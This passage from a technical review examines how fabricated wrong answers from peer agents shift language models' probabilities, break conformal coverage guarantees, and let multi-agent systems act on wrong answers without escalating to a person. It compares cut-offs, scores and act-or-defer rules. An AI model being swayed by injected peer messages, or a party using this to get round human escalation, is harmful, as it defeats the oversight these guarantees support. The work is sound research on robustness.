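With the shared cut-off, coverage fell below 80% at t ≈ 0.65 for Qwen2.5-7B and at t ≈ 0.80 for Mistral-7B. Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B stayed above 80% throughout. So for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, part of the measured shift would be enough to cause a serious loss of coverage.

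The curve does not show how many peers would produce that part, since t = 0.5 does not mean three peers. Hu and Su call the curve an illustration on a synthetic scale. The values of t also depend on the formula. If the probability in the example fell in a straight line between the same two measurements, 0.55 and 0.09, it would cross the cut-off at t ≈ 0.93 instead of 0.87.

Experiments that did vary the number of peers give no reason to expect a simple conversion. Hu and Qu found that repeating one wrong line could be more persuasive than adding differently named speakers who each gave the wrong answer once. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) kept the number of agents constant and varied how many of them agreed. Llama3-70B conformed in 69.9% of cases when six agents agreed and in 32.6% when three did. In another set-up, Qwen2-72B conformed more often with five agreeing agents (39.9%)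 than with six (30.0%).

Qu and colleagues varied how many of six peers committed to an answer, but they balanced the committed peers between correct and wrong answers, so their results do not isolate the effect of the number of wrong peers. A developer who needs to know how many peers can be wrong before coverage falls below the guaranteed level has to measure coverage at each number of wrong peers.

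### Is the peer transcript part of the input?

Whether the input has changed depends on what counts as the input. Hu and Su define it as the question alone. They argue that developers state the guarantee for questions and calibrate on questions, and that the peers' messages come from outside. But the model receives the question and the transcript as a single text, and its parameters are the same in both tests. If the whole prompt is the input, the inputs change while the rule that turns them into scores stays the same, because every prompt in the peer conditions contains a peer transcript and no calibration prompt did.

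On this second description, the failure looks like covariate shift. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) defines this as a change in the distribution of inputs while the distribution of correct answers for any given input stays the same. Multiple-choice questions with a fixed answer key fit the definition, because the correct answer to a school science question does not depend on what six peers wrote beneath it.

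Solo calibration data cannot by themselves establish whether the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same when transcripts are added, because they include no prompts with transcripts. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that existing measures of change in this relation are ill-defined when calibration and test inputs do not fully overlap. Here the answer key provides the missing information, since it gives the correct answer to each question with or without a transcript.

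The same ambiguity arises whenever a description leaves out a relevant variable. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang, 2020) gives the example of a model that learns to predict heart disease from obesity in the general population and is then used at a rehabilitation centre for recent smokers. Smokers are often underweight but have a high risk of heart disease, so the relation between obesity and disease appears to have changed. If smoking is counted as an input and nothing else differs, the relation is the same and only the mix of patients has changed.

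*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) constructs a similar case by leaving educational attainment out of a model trained on data from West Virginia and applied to Maryland. The analogy with peer transcripts is imperfect because smoking affects who has heart disease, whereas a transcript changes only the model's score, not the correct answer.

The measured loss of coverage is the same under either description, because the probabilities, the prediction sets and the numbers of questions that leave and enter coverage do not depend on what the input is called. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that any type of shift affects the guarantee through the distributions of calibration and test scores. Those distributions differ here, so the rank argument fails under both descriptions.

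What a developer can claim depends on whether the guarantee is described as covering questions or prompts. If it covers questions, wrong answers from peers break it. If it covers prompts like those in the calibration set, it never covered prompts with peer transcripts, and the developer was wrong to apply it to them. A guarantee should therefore state what kinds of question the model answered during calibration and what it could see when answering them.

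A monitor that checks complete prompts, rather than only the questions, would immediately detect the transcripts of other agents' answers. Detecting them doesn't show whether those agents are wrong, but it does show that the model is working under conditions that were absent when it was calibrated alone.

Reweighting the calibration questions, the usual fix for covariate shift, doesn't restore coverage when calibration used only questions the model answered alone. If the input is the question, its distribution hasn't changed, so every weight is 1 and reweighting has no effect. If the input is the whole prompt, Tibshirani and colleagues' method requires that prompts containing other agents' transcripts could also have occurred during calibration, and they could not.

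## Choosing the error level, the cut-off and the score

A developer who calibrates on solo answers still has to choose an error level, decide whether several models will share a cut-off, and pick a score. None of these choices restores the coverage guarantee, but they change the measured loss of coverage, and some can make that loss seem to disappear.

### The error level

In Hu and Su's core run, the loss under unanimously wrong peers shrinks as the error level gets stricter.

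| Error level α | Promised coverage | Coverage with wrong peers | Loss | Miscoverage: promised and measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90% | 73.9% | 16.1 points | 10% and 26.1% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 86.4% | 8.6 points | 5% and 13.6% |
| 0.01 | 99% | about 100% | none | 1% and about 0% |

Moving from α = 0.10 to α = 0.05 roughly halves the coverage loss in percentage points, but it also halves the miscoverage that the developer promised not to exceed. Relative to that promise, the stricter level is no better. At α = 0.10 the sets miss the correct answer 2.6 times as often as promised, and at α = 0.05 they miss it 2.7 times as often.

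The same is true of the questions just above the cut-off, which lose the most coverage. Hu and Su report that the pooled predictor's coverage there is 21.3 points below target at α = 0.05 and 42.6 points below at α = 0.10. Miscoverage is therefore 26.3% and 52.6%, a little over five times the error level in both cases.

Wrong peers reduce coverage by fewer points at α = 0.05 than at α = 0.10 because they leave many correct answers with probabilities between the two cut-offs. Lowering the cut-off to the α = 0.05 value therefore adds 12.5 points of coverage when the peers are wrong, but only 5 when the models answer alone. A developer who promised 90% coverage and calibrated for 95% as a safety margin would still have fallen short in this test, where coverage with wrong peers was 86.4%. A margin large enough for these models and peers could be too small for others.

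The 19-question example illustrates the strictest level, using the same probabilities as before. The model gives the correct answer, A, a probability of 0.55 when it is alone and 0.09 after it has read the answers of six peers who chose B.

| Error level α | Rank of the score that sets the cut-off | Cut-off | Set when alone | Set after reading the peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 18th of 19 | 0.12 | {A, B} | {B} |
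| 0.05 | 19th of 19 | 0.04 | {A, B, C, D} | {A, B} |
| 0.01 | 20th of 19 | none | {A, B, C, D} | {A, B, C, D} |

At α = 0.01, the cut-off would be the 20th of 19 scores, which does not exist, so the procedure keeps every answer and the peers cannot make it drop the correct one. A developer needs at least 99 calibration questions to get a cut-off at this level.

Hu and Su had enough data for a cut-off at that level, with about 600 question–model pairs in each calibration set of the smallest run. The result was nearly the same, because the cut-off was so low that the sets excluded almost nothing. The fact that coverage did not fall at α = 0.01 is therefore no evidence that the models resist their peers' influence. Reports of coverage at a strict error level should also give the average set size, so that readers can see whether the sets exclude many answers.

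Set size is also the price of the more moderate change from 0.10 to 0.05. With wrong peers, the pooled predictor's average set grew from 2.44 to 3.31 of the four options, which leaves fewer questions on which a system could act without asking a person. The price depends heavily on the task. In Wang and colleagues' debates, where the questions had ten options and the cut-offs came from the debates themselves, the same change increased the average final-round set from 3.94 to 6.91 options in law and from 2.13 to 3.84 in engineering. In mathematics it went only from 0.98 to 1.01. (An average below one means that some sets were empty.)

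Doula and Mühlhäuser found a similar pattern when temperature or numerical precision differed between calibration and use. Coverage could fall well below target at every error level they tried, from 0.05 to 0.30.

### One cut-off for all models or one for each

When several models answer questions in the same system, a developer can pool their calibration scores to compute one shared cut-off, or compute a separate cut-off for each model from its own solo answers. The second option is calibration by group, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, with each model as a group.

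A shared cut-off guarantees coverage only for the mixture as a whole, and coverage can differ widely between the groups within it. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) had models write longer texts on eight kinds of subject. They then removed the most uncertain claims, aiming for at least 80% of the texts to contain only correct claims. With one shared cut-off, 65.1% of Gemma-3-12B's texts about artworks and 87.7% of its texts about films contained only correct claims. With a separate cut-off for each kind of subject, all eight rates were between 79% and 81%.

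Hu and Su's four core models differ even more. The shared cut-off at α = 0.10 was a probability of 0.000388.

| Model | Its own cut-off | Solo answers giving the correct option less than 0.001 | Coverage with wrong peers, shared cut-off | Coverage with wrong peers, own cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.012596 | 1.7% | 99.3% | about 72% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.000499 | 12.3% | 90.6% | 90% |
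| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.000124 | 13.7% | 37.5% | 61% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.000025 | 20.7% | 68.4% | about 74% |

The cut-offs are tiny because these models are often confidently wrong. Gemma, Qwen and Mistral each gave the correct answer a probability below 0.001 on more than a tenth of the questions. At α = 0.10, the cut-off is the tenth percentile of these probabilities, so it is also below 0.001, regardless of how the models did on the other questions. Average confidence is a poor guide to the cut-off. Llama gave the correct answer the lowest average probability of the four, 0.557, but has by far the highest cut-off because it rarely gave the correct answer a probability near zero.

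Llama seems unaffected by wrong peers under the shared cut-off because that cut-off is about one thirty-second of Llama's own. Llama's sets therefore include options that its own calibration would have excluded. Before any peers appear, the shared cut-off gives Llama more than 98% coverage, above the guaranteed 90%, while Mistral gets less than 90% because its own cut-off is lower than the shared one. When the peers are wrong, Llama's extra coverage offsets nearly all of the loss.

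Llama is the least confident model, but the other three pull the shared cut-off down. When Hu and Su left Llama out, the cut-off fell further, from 0.000388 to 0.000098.

Separate cut-offs make the comparison between models fair, but they do not reduce the overall loss of coverage. When peers give wrong answers, coverage averages about 74% over the four models with either shared or separate cut-offs. Separate cut-offs raise coverage for Qwen and Mistral, but Llama's coverage falls enough to offset those gains. Gemma's hardly changes because its own cut-off is close to the shared one. Three of the four models remain far below 90%.

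At α = 0.05, where the promised coverage is 95%, separate cut-offs bring Qwen to about 90% and Mistral to about 88%. Qwen's sets still miss the correct answer about twice as often as promised, and Mistral's about 2.4 times as often. Hu and Su attribute most of the loss at this level to the shared cut-off and write that separate cut-offs largely rescue the two models, which is too generous given these miss rates. At α = 0.10 the factors were 3.9 for Qwen and about 2.6 for Mistral, so the improvement is real for Qwen but small for Mistral.

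A comparison of three sizes of Qwen2.5 produced a second misleading result. Hu and Su gave the models the same cut-off and tested them on all seven task types with unanimously wrong peers.

| Model | Flip rate | Average fall in the correct answer's probability | Coverage with wrong peers, shared cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.8% | 0.301 | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.3% | 0.290 | 45.2% |
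| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.7% | 0.528 | 48.1% |

The peers changed the smallest model's answers about as often as the 3B model's, and moved the two models' probabilities about equally far. Yet coverage barely changed for the smallest model and collapsed for the 3B model. Hu and Su suggest that this is because the 3B model's probabilities are sharper when it answers alone. Giving each model size its own cut-off reduced the 51-point difference to 8 points.

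A drawback of separate cut-offs is that each is based on less data, about 150 questions per model in Hu and Su's smallest run, and coverage with wrong peers can be very sensitive to where the cut-off falls. In the version of the test with one senior peer, the standard deviation of Qwen2.5-7B's coverage across random splits was 3.2 points when it answered alone and 16.5 points with wrong peers. A figure for a single model, such as 61%, is therefore much less certain than the average over all four.

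The system also needs to know which model produced each answer. Otherwise, it can compute a cut-off for every model and always apply the lowest. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that this rule keeps the promised coverage for every group, as long as new cases in a group are exchangeable with its calibration cases. Their groups were combinations of temperature and numerical precision. On CommonsenseQA, a test with five options per question, the rule's coverage averaged 97.4% across eight models, but the average set grew from 2.0 to 3.8 options. If the models were calibrated without seeing other agents' answers, the rule would guarantee coverage only when they answer alone.

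Averaging the models' probabilities before calibration avoids the choice between shared and separate cut-offs. At α = 0.10, the pooled predictor's cut-off was 0.103, more than 250 times the shared one. The average is close to zero only when all four models give the correct answer almost no probability, and a single model at 0.50 raises it to at least 0.125. Even with the higher cut-off, coverage fell to 75.7% with wrong peers, because all four models had read the same transcript and their probabilities tended to move together.

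### Other scores

The score used so far is one minus the probability of the answer. Papers often call it LAC, for "least ambiguous classifier". A common alternative, adaptive prediction sets (APS), ranks the options from most to least probable and adds up their probabilities in that order. An answer's score is the running total at that answer. For a new question, the method adds options to the set, starting with the most probable, until the running total reaches the calibrated threshold.

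In the 19-question example, the model alone puts A first, so A's score is 0.55. After the model reads its peers' answers, B comes first with 0.86 and A second, so A's score is 0.86 + 0.09 = 0.95. With a threshold of 0.80, the set is {A, B} when the model is alone and {B} after it reads the peers' answers. The correct answer, A, drops out as it did with the simpler score.

In Hu and Su's experiment, however, APS lost almost no coverage. On the questions just above the cut-off, where the simpler score did worst, coverage under APS changed by between −3 and +6 points. This is because the calibrated threshold was 0.9997 and the sets contained an average of 4.0 of the four options. A set that contains every option always contains the correct one, so Hu and Su are right not to count this as robustness.

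The threshold probably ended up so high because the APS score is close to 1 both when the model is confidently right and when it is confidently wrong. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9998, the running total at that answer is 0.9998. If the model is confident in a wrong answer and ranks the correct one second or third, the total at the correct answer is also close to 1. When models are nearly certain on many questions, the threshold therefore has to be close to 1, and the sets then include more options to reach it.

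Regularised APS (RAPS) is designed to prevent such large sets by adding a small penalty to the scores of low-ranked options. Hu and Su did not report RAPS results. Doula and Mühlhäuser compared all three scores under a different kind of mismatch, in which the model ran at a temperature of 0.5 with 4-bit precision and the cut-off came from another setting. The figures below are for CommonsenseQA at α = 0.10, averaged over their eight models.

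| Score | Coverage, same setting | Average set, same setting | Average coverage, different setting | Coverage, worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus the probability | 91.2% | 2.0 of 5 | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| APS | 98.3% | 3.7 of 5 | 88.8% | 82.2% |
| RAPS | 96.4% | 3.2 of 5 | 89.8% | 83.7% |

APS and RAPS have higher coverage after the mismatch, but they also start higher, with much larger sets. Coverage falls from the matched setting to the worst mismatch by 12.3 points with the simple score, 16.1 with APS and 12.7 with RAPS. The larger sets leave more room for coverage to fall, but a developer could also get that room by choosing a stricter α. These results come from mismatches in temperature and precision, so they don't show how RAPS would perform when peers are wrong.

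Rubashevskii and colleagues instead adjust the score to the question. They use a small neural network to estimate the score from the prompt, then divide the actual score by that estimate before calibrating. For Mistral-7B's texts, this reduced the average deviation from the 80% target across subjects from 3.6 points to 0.9, without using subject labels as input. If the network's only input is the question, though, the adjustment is the same with and without peers, so it can't correct for the effect of peers' answers on the probabilities.

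When a model does not provide its answer probabilities, a developer can ask it to state them. Wang and colleagues did this with three agents and averaged the stated probabilities. In 0.77% of cases, they could not extract usable numbers and gave every option the same probability. Such noise can make the sets larger, but it does not invalidate the guarantee. At α = 0.10, coverage was between 87.6% and 93.2% across ten datasets and four debate rounds.

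Their cut-offs also give some indication of how a solo-calibrated system would perform in live debates. In the opening round the agents had not yet seen each other's answers, so the cut-off for that round is a solo one. At α = 0.05, the cut-off needed was lower in the final round than in the opening round for nine of the ten datasets. In law it fell from 0.020 to 0.003. Keeping the opening cut-off would have excluded too many correct answers in the final round of those nine. At α = 0.10, the cut-off fell for seven datasets but rose for chemistry, physics and mathematics, where the opening cut-off would have given more coverage than promised. Wang and colleagues do not report how much coverage would have changed if the cut-off had stayed the same. The agents also had more time to reconsider, so their peers' answers may not account for the whole change.

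Hu and Su state that fabricated wrong answers from peers make coverage collapse in the same way when the models write down their probabilities. They give no figures, because nobody could reproduce those runs from the data they released. Until someone publishes figures, a developer who uses written probabilities has to measure the loss of coverage directly.

### What each choice buys and costs

For most systems, the clearest test uses the simple score with a separate cut-off for each model, because every model then starts with the same solo coverage. The developer can then choose α by weighing coverage when peers give wrong answers against set size.

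| Choice | What it buys | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05 instead of 0.10 | Coverage with wrong peers of 86.4% instead of 73.9% | Larger sets (3.31 instead of 2.44 of four options for the pooled predictor), and still 2.7 times the promised miscoverage |
| α = 0.01 | No measured loss | Sets that exclude almost nothing |
| One shared cut-off | More calibration data, and no need to know which model answered | Coverage only for the mixture, so one model can look immune and another unusually weak |
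| A cut-off for each model | The promised solo coverage for every model | Less data per cut-off, and the same average loss with wrong peers |
| The lowest of the models' cut-offs | At least the promised solo coverage, whichever model answers | Larger sets for most models |
| APS or RAPS | Extra coverage to begin with | Larger sets, and a similar or greater loss when conditions change |
| Probabilities the model writes down | Works with models that do not provide answer probabilities | Noisier scores, which can enlarge the sets, and no published figure for the loss with wrong peers |

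## Deciding when to act on a prediction set and when to ask a person

A simple rule for using prediction sets is to act when the set contains one answer and to pass the question to a person (escalation) when it contains several. Under this rule, peers that push the correct answer out of the set can also leave a single wrong answer in it, and the system may then act on that answer without asking anyone.

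### Conformal Social Choice

Wang and colleagues built this rule into their debate system and named the method Conformal Social Choice. It handles each question in five steps.

1. Three agents (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) debate for four rounds. From the second round on, each agent reads a summary of the others' reasoning and probabilities from the round before.
2. In every round, each agent states a probability for every option.
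3. The system averages the three agents' probabilities with equal weights.
4. It keeps each option whose average reaches the cut-off for that round. The cut-offs come from calibration questions that went through the same debate.
5. It acts on a singleton set, escalates a larger set together with the remaining options, and sends a question with an empty set for full manual review.

Empty sets occur when the cut-off is high. In mathematics at α = 0.10, an answer needed an average probability of at least 0.874 to enter the final-round set. If the agents split evenly between two answers, neither answer reaches that cut-off. A set can't hold two answers when the cut-off is above 0.5, so the system either acts on a single answer or asks for a full review.

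The coverage guarantee also limits wrong actions, provided the developer fixes the round in advance. When the system acts on a wrong answer, its prediction set doesn't contain the correct one, so at α = 0.05 it acts wrongly on at most 5% of all questions on average. More than 5% of its actions can still be wrong, because it acts on only some of the questions.

### How many unanimous errors the rule catches

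Wang and colleagues tested the method on 4,158 ten-option questions from eight MMLU-Pro subjects and on two four-option benchmarks, GPQA and LogiQA (logical reasoning). At α = 0.05, coverage in individual rounds ranged from 93.0% to 97.6%. Over 20 random splits of the MMLU-Pro questions, average coverage in every subject and round stayed within 1.3 percentage points of the target.

A second team of agents, with Amazon Nova Pro in place of Qwen, had lower coverage in physics, between 90.5% and 92.6%, which is up to 4.5 points below the target. The standard deviation at this level was at most 1.7 points in the first team's repeated splits, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

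The three agents at first disagreed on 1,963 of the MMLU-Pro test questions, and on 469 of these (23.9%) they ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. This share was 14.2% after the agents had read each other's answers once, and it grew with each further round. The debates also ended in a unanimous error on 117 questions where the agents had agreed from the start. A system that acted whenever the agents agreed would have acted on all 586 unanimous errors.

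At α = 0.05, the final-round set held more than one answer in 480 of the 586 cases (81.9%), so the rule would have sent those cases to a person. The table gives this share for five of the subjects, along with the share of unanimous correct answers that the rule would also have sent to a person.

| Subject | Unanimous errors | Escalated | Unanimous correct answers | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
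| Law | 162 | 97.5% | 344 | 95.9% |
| Engineering | 83 | 88.0% | 375 | 41.1% |
| Chemistry | 63 | 82.5% | 494 | 18.8% |
| Physics | 58 | 70.7% | 570 | 8.4% |
| Mathematics | 35 | 11.4% | 631 | 0.6% |
| All eight subjects | 586 | 81.9% | 3,434 | 31.9% |

In law, where the rule has its best-looking result of 97.5%, it escalates almost everything. There, 32% of the unanimous answers are wrong, as are 32% of those the rule escalates, so escalation hardly separates wrong answers from right ones.

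The low figure in mathematics has a different cause. Only 5.2% of the mathematics questions ended in a unanimous error, and α = 0.05 allows the sets to miss the correct answer on 5% of questions. The procedure can therefore let nearly all of these errors through and still meet its coverage guarantee. In law, 29% of the questions ended in a unanimous error. To keep misses near 5%, the procedure had to include the correct answer alongside the agents' wrong one in most of those sets, which made them too large to act on. A developer who wants to catch rare errors needs an α well below the rate at which the agents are wrong.

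Across all eight subjects, 14.6% of the unanimous answers were wrong, but only about 4.3% of those the rule did not escalate were wrong. The rule sent 480 wrong answers to a person, along with about 1,100 correct ones. On LogiQA and GPQA it caught a larger share of the unanimous errors (90.8% and 87.3%), but it also escalated 74.2% and 61.6% of the correct unanimous answers.

### Simple confidence rules do nearly as well

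A developer could skip the prediction sets and ask a person whenever the agents' average probability for the top answer is too low. Wang and colleagues compared their method with three rules that don't use prediction sets, on the same final-round answers. Two use the probability of the top answer, and the third uses entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the options.

| Rule | Unanimous errors escalated | Unanimous correct answers escalated |
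|---|---|---|
| Act on a singleton set | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| Act if the top answer has at least 0.95 | 79.4% | 26.8% |
| Act above a threshold tuned on calibration questions | 79.7% | 33.5% |
| Act below an entropy limit tuned on calibration questions | 80.0% | 35.1% |

The fixed threshold of 0.95 needs no calibration data and catches almost as many errors while escalating to a person less often. In mathematics, it escalated 60.0% of the unanimous errors, compared with 11.4% for the singleton rule, but it also escalated 6.3% of the correct answers, compared with 0.6% for the singleton rule. In chemistry, the singleton rule caught 82.5% of the errors and the two tuned rules caught only 62% to 67%, although the tuned rules escalated far fewer correct answers.

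Prediction sets add a coverage guarantee and a shortlist for the person who takes over. The shortlist is useful only if it contains the correct answer, so its value depends on the guarantee. Wang and colleagues do not claim that prediction sets pick out errors better.

### Stopping at the first singleton

Running all four rounds takes twelve model calls per question. Stopping as soon as one answer remains in the prediction set can save some of these calls. Wang and colleagues tried this at α = 0.05 and compared it with stopping as soon as the agents agree. The accuracy figures cover the questions that each rule settled before the final round.

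| Subject | Accuracy, stopping at agreement | Accuracy, stopping at a singleton | Questions that reach a singleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 67.9% | 90.0% | 6.2% |
| Engineering | 82.6% | 95.5% | 52.6% |
| Physics | 90.9% | 95.7% | 87.2% |
| Mathematics | 94.9% | 94.6% | 98.2% |

The 22-point gain in law is based on about 30 questions, 27 of which the system answered correctly. The gains come from leaving harder questions to people, and Wang and colleagues describe them as a selection effect rather than better reasoning.

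The guarantee holds for each round separately, so it does not apply to a system that stops at the first singleton, which could be wrong in any of the four rounds. If the misses fell on different questions in each round, as many as 20% of questions could have a set without the correct answer in at least one round, even though the miss rate in each round is no more than 5%.

Dividing the error level by the number of rounds, so that each runs at α = 0.0125, would restore a guarantee for all four rounds together. The results at the slightly stricter α = 0.01 indicate how large the prediction sets would be. Final-round sets at that level averaged 4.0 of the ten options in mathematics and 9.2 in law, where the system never reached a set with only one answer.

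At α = 0.01, longer debates made the prediction sets larger in most subjects. Debate makes the agents more confident, including on the few questions they still get wrong. At this level, those questions determine the cut-off and push it towards zero.

### The same rule with a solo cut-off

In the 19-question example, A is correct, and the solo cut-off for α = 0.10 gives the set {A, B} when the model answers alone. The system would then send the question to a person, who could pick A. After the model reads six peers who all choose B, the set shrinks to {B}, and the system acts on that wrong answer without asking anyone. At α = 0.05, both answers stay in the set, so the system still asks.

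To measure how often this happens, Hu and Su set the pooled predictor's cut-off on solo answers and applied the singleton rule after six peers had unanimously given a wrong answer. They then recorded how often the set contained only the wrong answer, among questions on which the peers had changed the top answer from right to wrong. They did the same for single models. The rates are for α = 0.10.

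| Predictor | Acts on the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Four models pooled | 12.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.4% |

The largest model does worst by far. It was also the most confident when it answered alone, giving the correct answer an average probability of 0.883. Gemma's rate is close to zero because its sets rarely shrink to one answer. When peers changed its top answer, its sets still held an average of 3.0 of the four options.

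Pooling offers some protection, because one model that still favours the correct answer can keep it in the set.

The pooled rate of 12.1% is imprecise. The top answer changed on 64 questions in a typical split, so the rate represents about eight of them, and its standard deviation across splits is 5.5 percentage points. These figures come from one seed and the transcript with one senior peer. Over all three seeds, the rate averaged 13.5% with the senior peer and 15.8% without.

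The pooled system acted less often after the models read wrong answers from their peers, but the actions it still took were much worse. It acted on 44.6% of questions when the models answered alone and on 9.2% after they read the wrong answers. With about 150 test questions per split, 9.2% is about 14 actions, and in around eight of them the peers would have turned a right answer into a wrong one. A developer who tracked only the escalation rate would miss these errors because the system would appear more cautious.

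Questions escalated to a person can also have prediction sets that lack the correct answer. Coverage for the pooled predictor was 75.7%, so 24.3% of the sets lacked the correct answer. Since the system acted on only 9.2% of questions, at least 15% of all questions went to a person with a shortlist that omitted the correct answer. Reviewers should therefore know that the list may be incomplete, and they need to be free to choose an answer that is not on it.

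At α = 0.05, the pooled system acted on the wrong answer in 1.9% of the cases where the peers had changed its top answer, down from 12.1%. Much of this improvement comes from asking a person nearly every time, since the system acted on only 2.6% of all questions with wrong peers. The APS score reduced the wrong-answer rate in those changed cases to zero, also by asking a person nearly every time. With APS, the system acted on just 4.5% of questions even when no peers were present.

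### Why 81.9% and 12.1% cannot be compared directly

Wang and colleagues' rule let through 18.1% of the unanimous errors, while Hu and Su's solo cut-off acted on the wrong answer in 12.1% of their cases. These figures don't show that the solo cut-off is better, because the first is a share of errors and the second is a share of cases.

| | Wang and colleagues | Hu and Su |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the cut-off | Completed debates | Solo answers |
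| Peers | Live agents, sometimes wrong | Six invented peers, always wrong |
| Questions counted | All 586 that ended in a unanimous error | Those on which the top answer went from right to wrong |
| Options per question | Ten | Four |
| Error level | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| What the percentage measures | Sets with more than one answer (81.9%) | Sets with only the wrong answer (12.1%) |

The choice of questions matters most. Wang and colleagues include questions that the agents got wrong from the start. Hu and Su leave out every question that the pooled predictor got wrong on its own, although a system can also act on a wrong answer to those questions. Their 12.1% is therefore neither the share of all questions on which the system acts wrongly nor the share of its actions that are wrong.

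Hu and Su's experiment defeats Wang and colleagues' decision rule when it uses a cut-off calibrated on agents answering alone. Wang and colleagues calibrated the rule on complete debates, so their cut-off already accounted for ordinary peer influence. Hu and Su present their result as a defeat of this defence, but it does not contradict the guarantee for an unchanged debate.

Hu and Su's data indicate that the mismatch between calibration and use accounts for most of the failure. When they set the cut-off using answers given after the model had read the same kind of wrong peer answers, the rate of acting on the wrong answer fell from 12.1% to 2.6%, although the system then acted on very few questions.

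They object to calibrating on peers' answers because someone who controls the peers' messages can wait until the developer has fixed the cut-off and then change what the agents read. The same problem applies to debate-calibrated systems, because their cut-off was set on debates without fabricated messages. Neither paper inserted fabricated peers into a debate-calibrated system, so how much coverage such a system would lose is unknown.

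Until someone tests that, a system whose cut-off was calibrated on models answering alone should not act on single-answer prediction sets once its models can read other agents' answers. Hu and Su recommend this wherever peers can influence the model. Their advice seems too strict for a system that was calibrated on debates and runs in a closed environment, but it is sensible if outsiders can write to the channel the agents read.

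### Putting a limit on wrong actions

The guarantee in Conformal Social Choice applies to prediction sets, but a developer who automates decisions mostly wants to know how often the system will act wrongly. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, June 2026) lets the user set a budget, β, for the share of all questions on which the system may act and be wrong. The limit also holds when the system stops early. The paper shares four authors with the earlier one and uses the same three agents.

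The method first reduces the debate so far to two numbers, the average probability of the top answer and its lead over the second. It then finds the calibration debates that had the most similar numbers in the same round and checks how often their top answer was correct. This share could be too optimistic, so the method subtracts two allowances:

lower bound = share correct among the k nearest debates − allowance for dissimilarity − √(ln(12/δ) / 2k).

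The first allowance covers differences between the nearest debates and the current one. The second covers chance. In it, δ is the accepted probability that the bounds fail, and 12 is the four rounds times the three neighbourhood sizes the method tries (128, 256 and 512). The method uses the highest of the three bounds. If that bound is high enough, the system acts. Otherwise it runs another round, and after the last round it asks a person.

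How high is high enough follows from the budget, which has three parts:

β = δ + ε + r.

Wang and colleagues set δ to 0.03 and ε to 0.02, where ε allows for the information lost when two numbers summarize a whole debate. Subtracting both from the budget leaves r, the risk the system may take when it acts, so the bound must be at least 1 − r. With a budget of 0.25, r is 0.20 and the bound must be at least 0.80.

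Suppose the top answer was correct in 490 of the 512 nearest debates, or 95.7%. The allowance for dissimilarity is 0.05, and the allowance for chance at k = 512 is 0.077. Subtracting both from 0.957 leaves a lower bound of 0.83, so the system acts.

The proof starts from the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, none of the bounds is too high. In that case, whenever the system acts, its answer is wrong with probability at most r given the two numbers, and at most r + ε given the full debate. Adding δ for the case in which a bound is too high gives β. Because δ covers all four rounds at once, the system may stop at any of them.

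The allowance for chance also makes strict budgets unusable. Even if all 512 neighbours were correct and no dissimilarity had to be subtracted, the bound would be 0.923. The budget therefore has to be at least about 0.127 before the system can act, so with these settings a developer who tolerates wrong actions on 10% of questions cannot automate any of them.

The budgets in the main experiments were much larger than that.

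| Benchmark | Budget β | Error rate after the last round | Questions acted on | Accuracy when acting | Wrong actions, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 33% | 8% | 84.4% | 96.4% | 3.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 22% | 5% | 75.5% | 97.1% | 2.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 38% | 16% | 71.1% | 93.9% | 4.4% |
| LogiQA | 31% | 24% | 27.9% | 88.9% | 3.2% |

Wang and colleagues stress that the method used only 9% to 12% of its budget on these benchmarks. This is largely because they chose each budget on training data so that the method would use at most 10% of it while acting as often as possible. The guarantee also means little at these settings, because every budget is larger than the error rate after the last round, so a system that always acted on the final answer would have stayed within it too.

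At a fixed budget of 15%, the system acted on 75% of the BBH questions, with an observed accuracy of 99%. It acted on 30% of the MMLU-Pro questions and none of the ARC-Challenge questions. As with the singleton rule, a simple threshold is a strong competitor. When Wang and colleagues tuned simpler rules to act equally often, those rules came within 1.6 points of the new method's accuracy. They claim the new method has the advantage of letting the user declare a budget beforehand instead of searching for a threshold on each task.

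Small calibration sets are another difficulty. On MuSR, a reasoning benchmark with 756 questions, the system acted in only two of ten random splits. On GPQA, with 546 questions, it acted on about half the questions and was right on 82.5% of those. This was with a budget of 77%, which would be unacceptable in any real application.

The guarantee also rests on more assumptions than ordinary coverage does. Both the allowance for dissimilarity and ε have to be large enough. If either might be too small, the probability of that adds to the budget. Wang and colleagues tested the first assumption by doubling the allowance, and the share of questions acted on fell by only one to three points.

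This approach also assumes exchangeability, so the calibration debates must be of the same kind as the new one. Fabricated peers would violate that assumption, as they do for prediction sets. In the 19-question example, they raise B to 0.86, a lead of 0.77 over A. If the top answer was usually right in calibration debates with a similar lead, the lower bound for B is high and the system acts on B.

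## Choosing models that hold their answers against peers

Coverage loss depends heavily on the model. When cut-offs were set from each model's solo answers, Gemma-2-9B kept its 90% coverage after reading wrong answers from six peers, while Qwen2.5-7B fell to 61%. Hu and Su recommend a short stress test that can give a developer an idea of this difference before calibrating any candidates.

### The stress test

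As in the coverage test, the model answers each question alone and then again after seeing six peers give the same wrong answer, but this test needs no calibration. The developer computes the flip rate, which is the share of questions on which the model switches from its own answer to the peers' answer. If probabilities are available, the developer also computes the average drop in the correct answer's probability.

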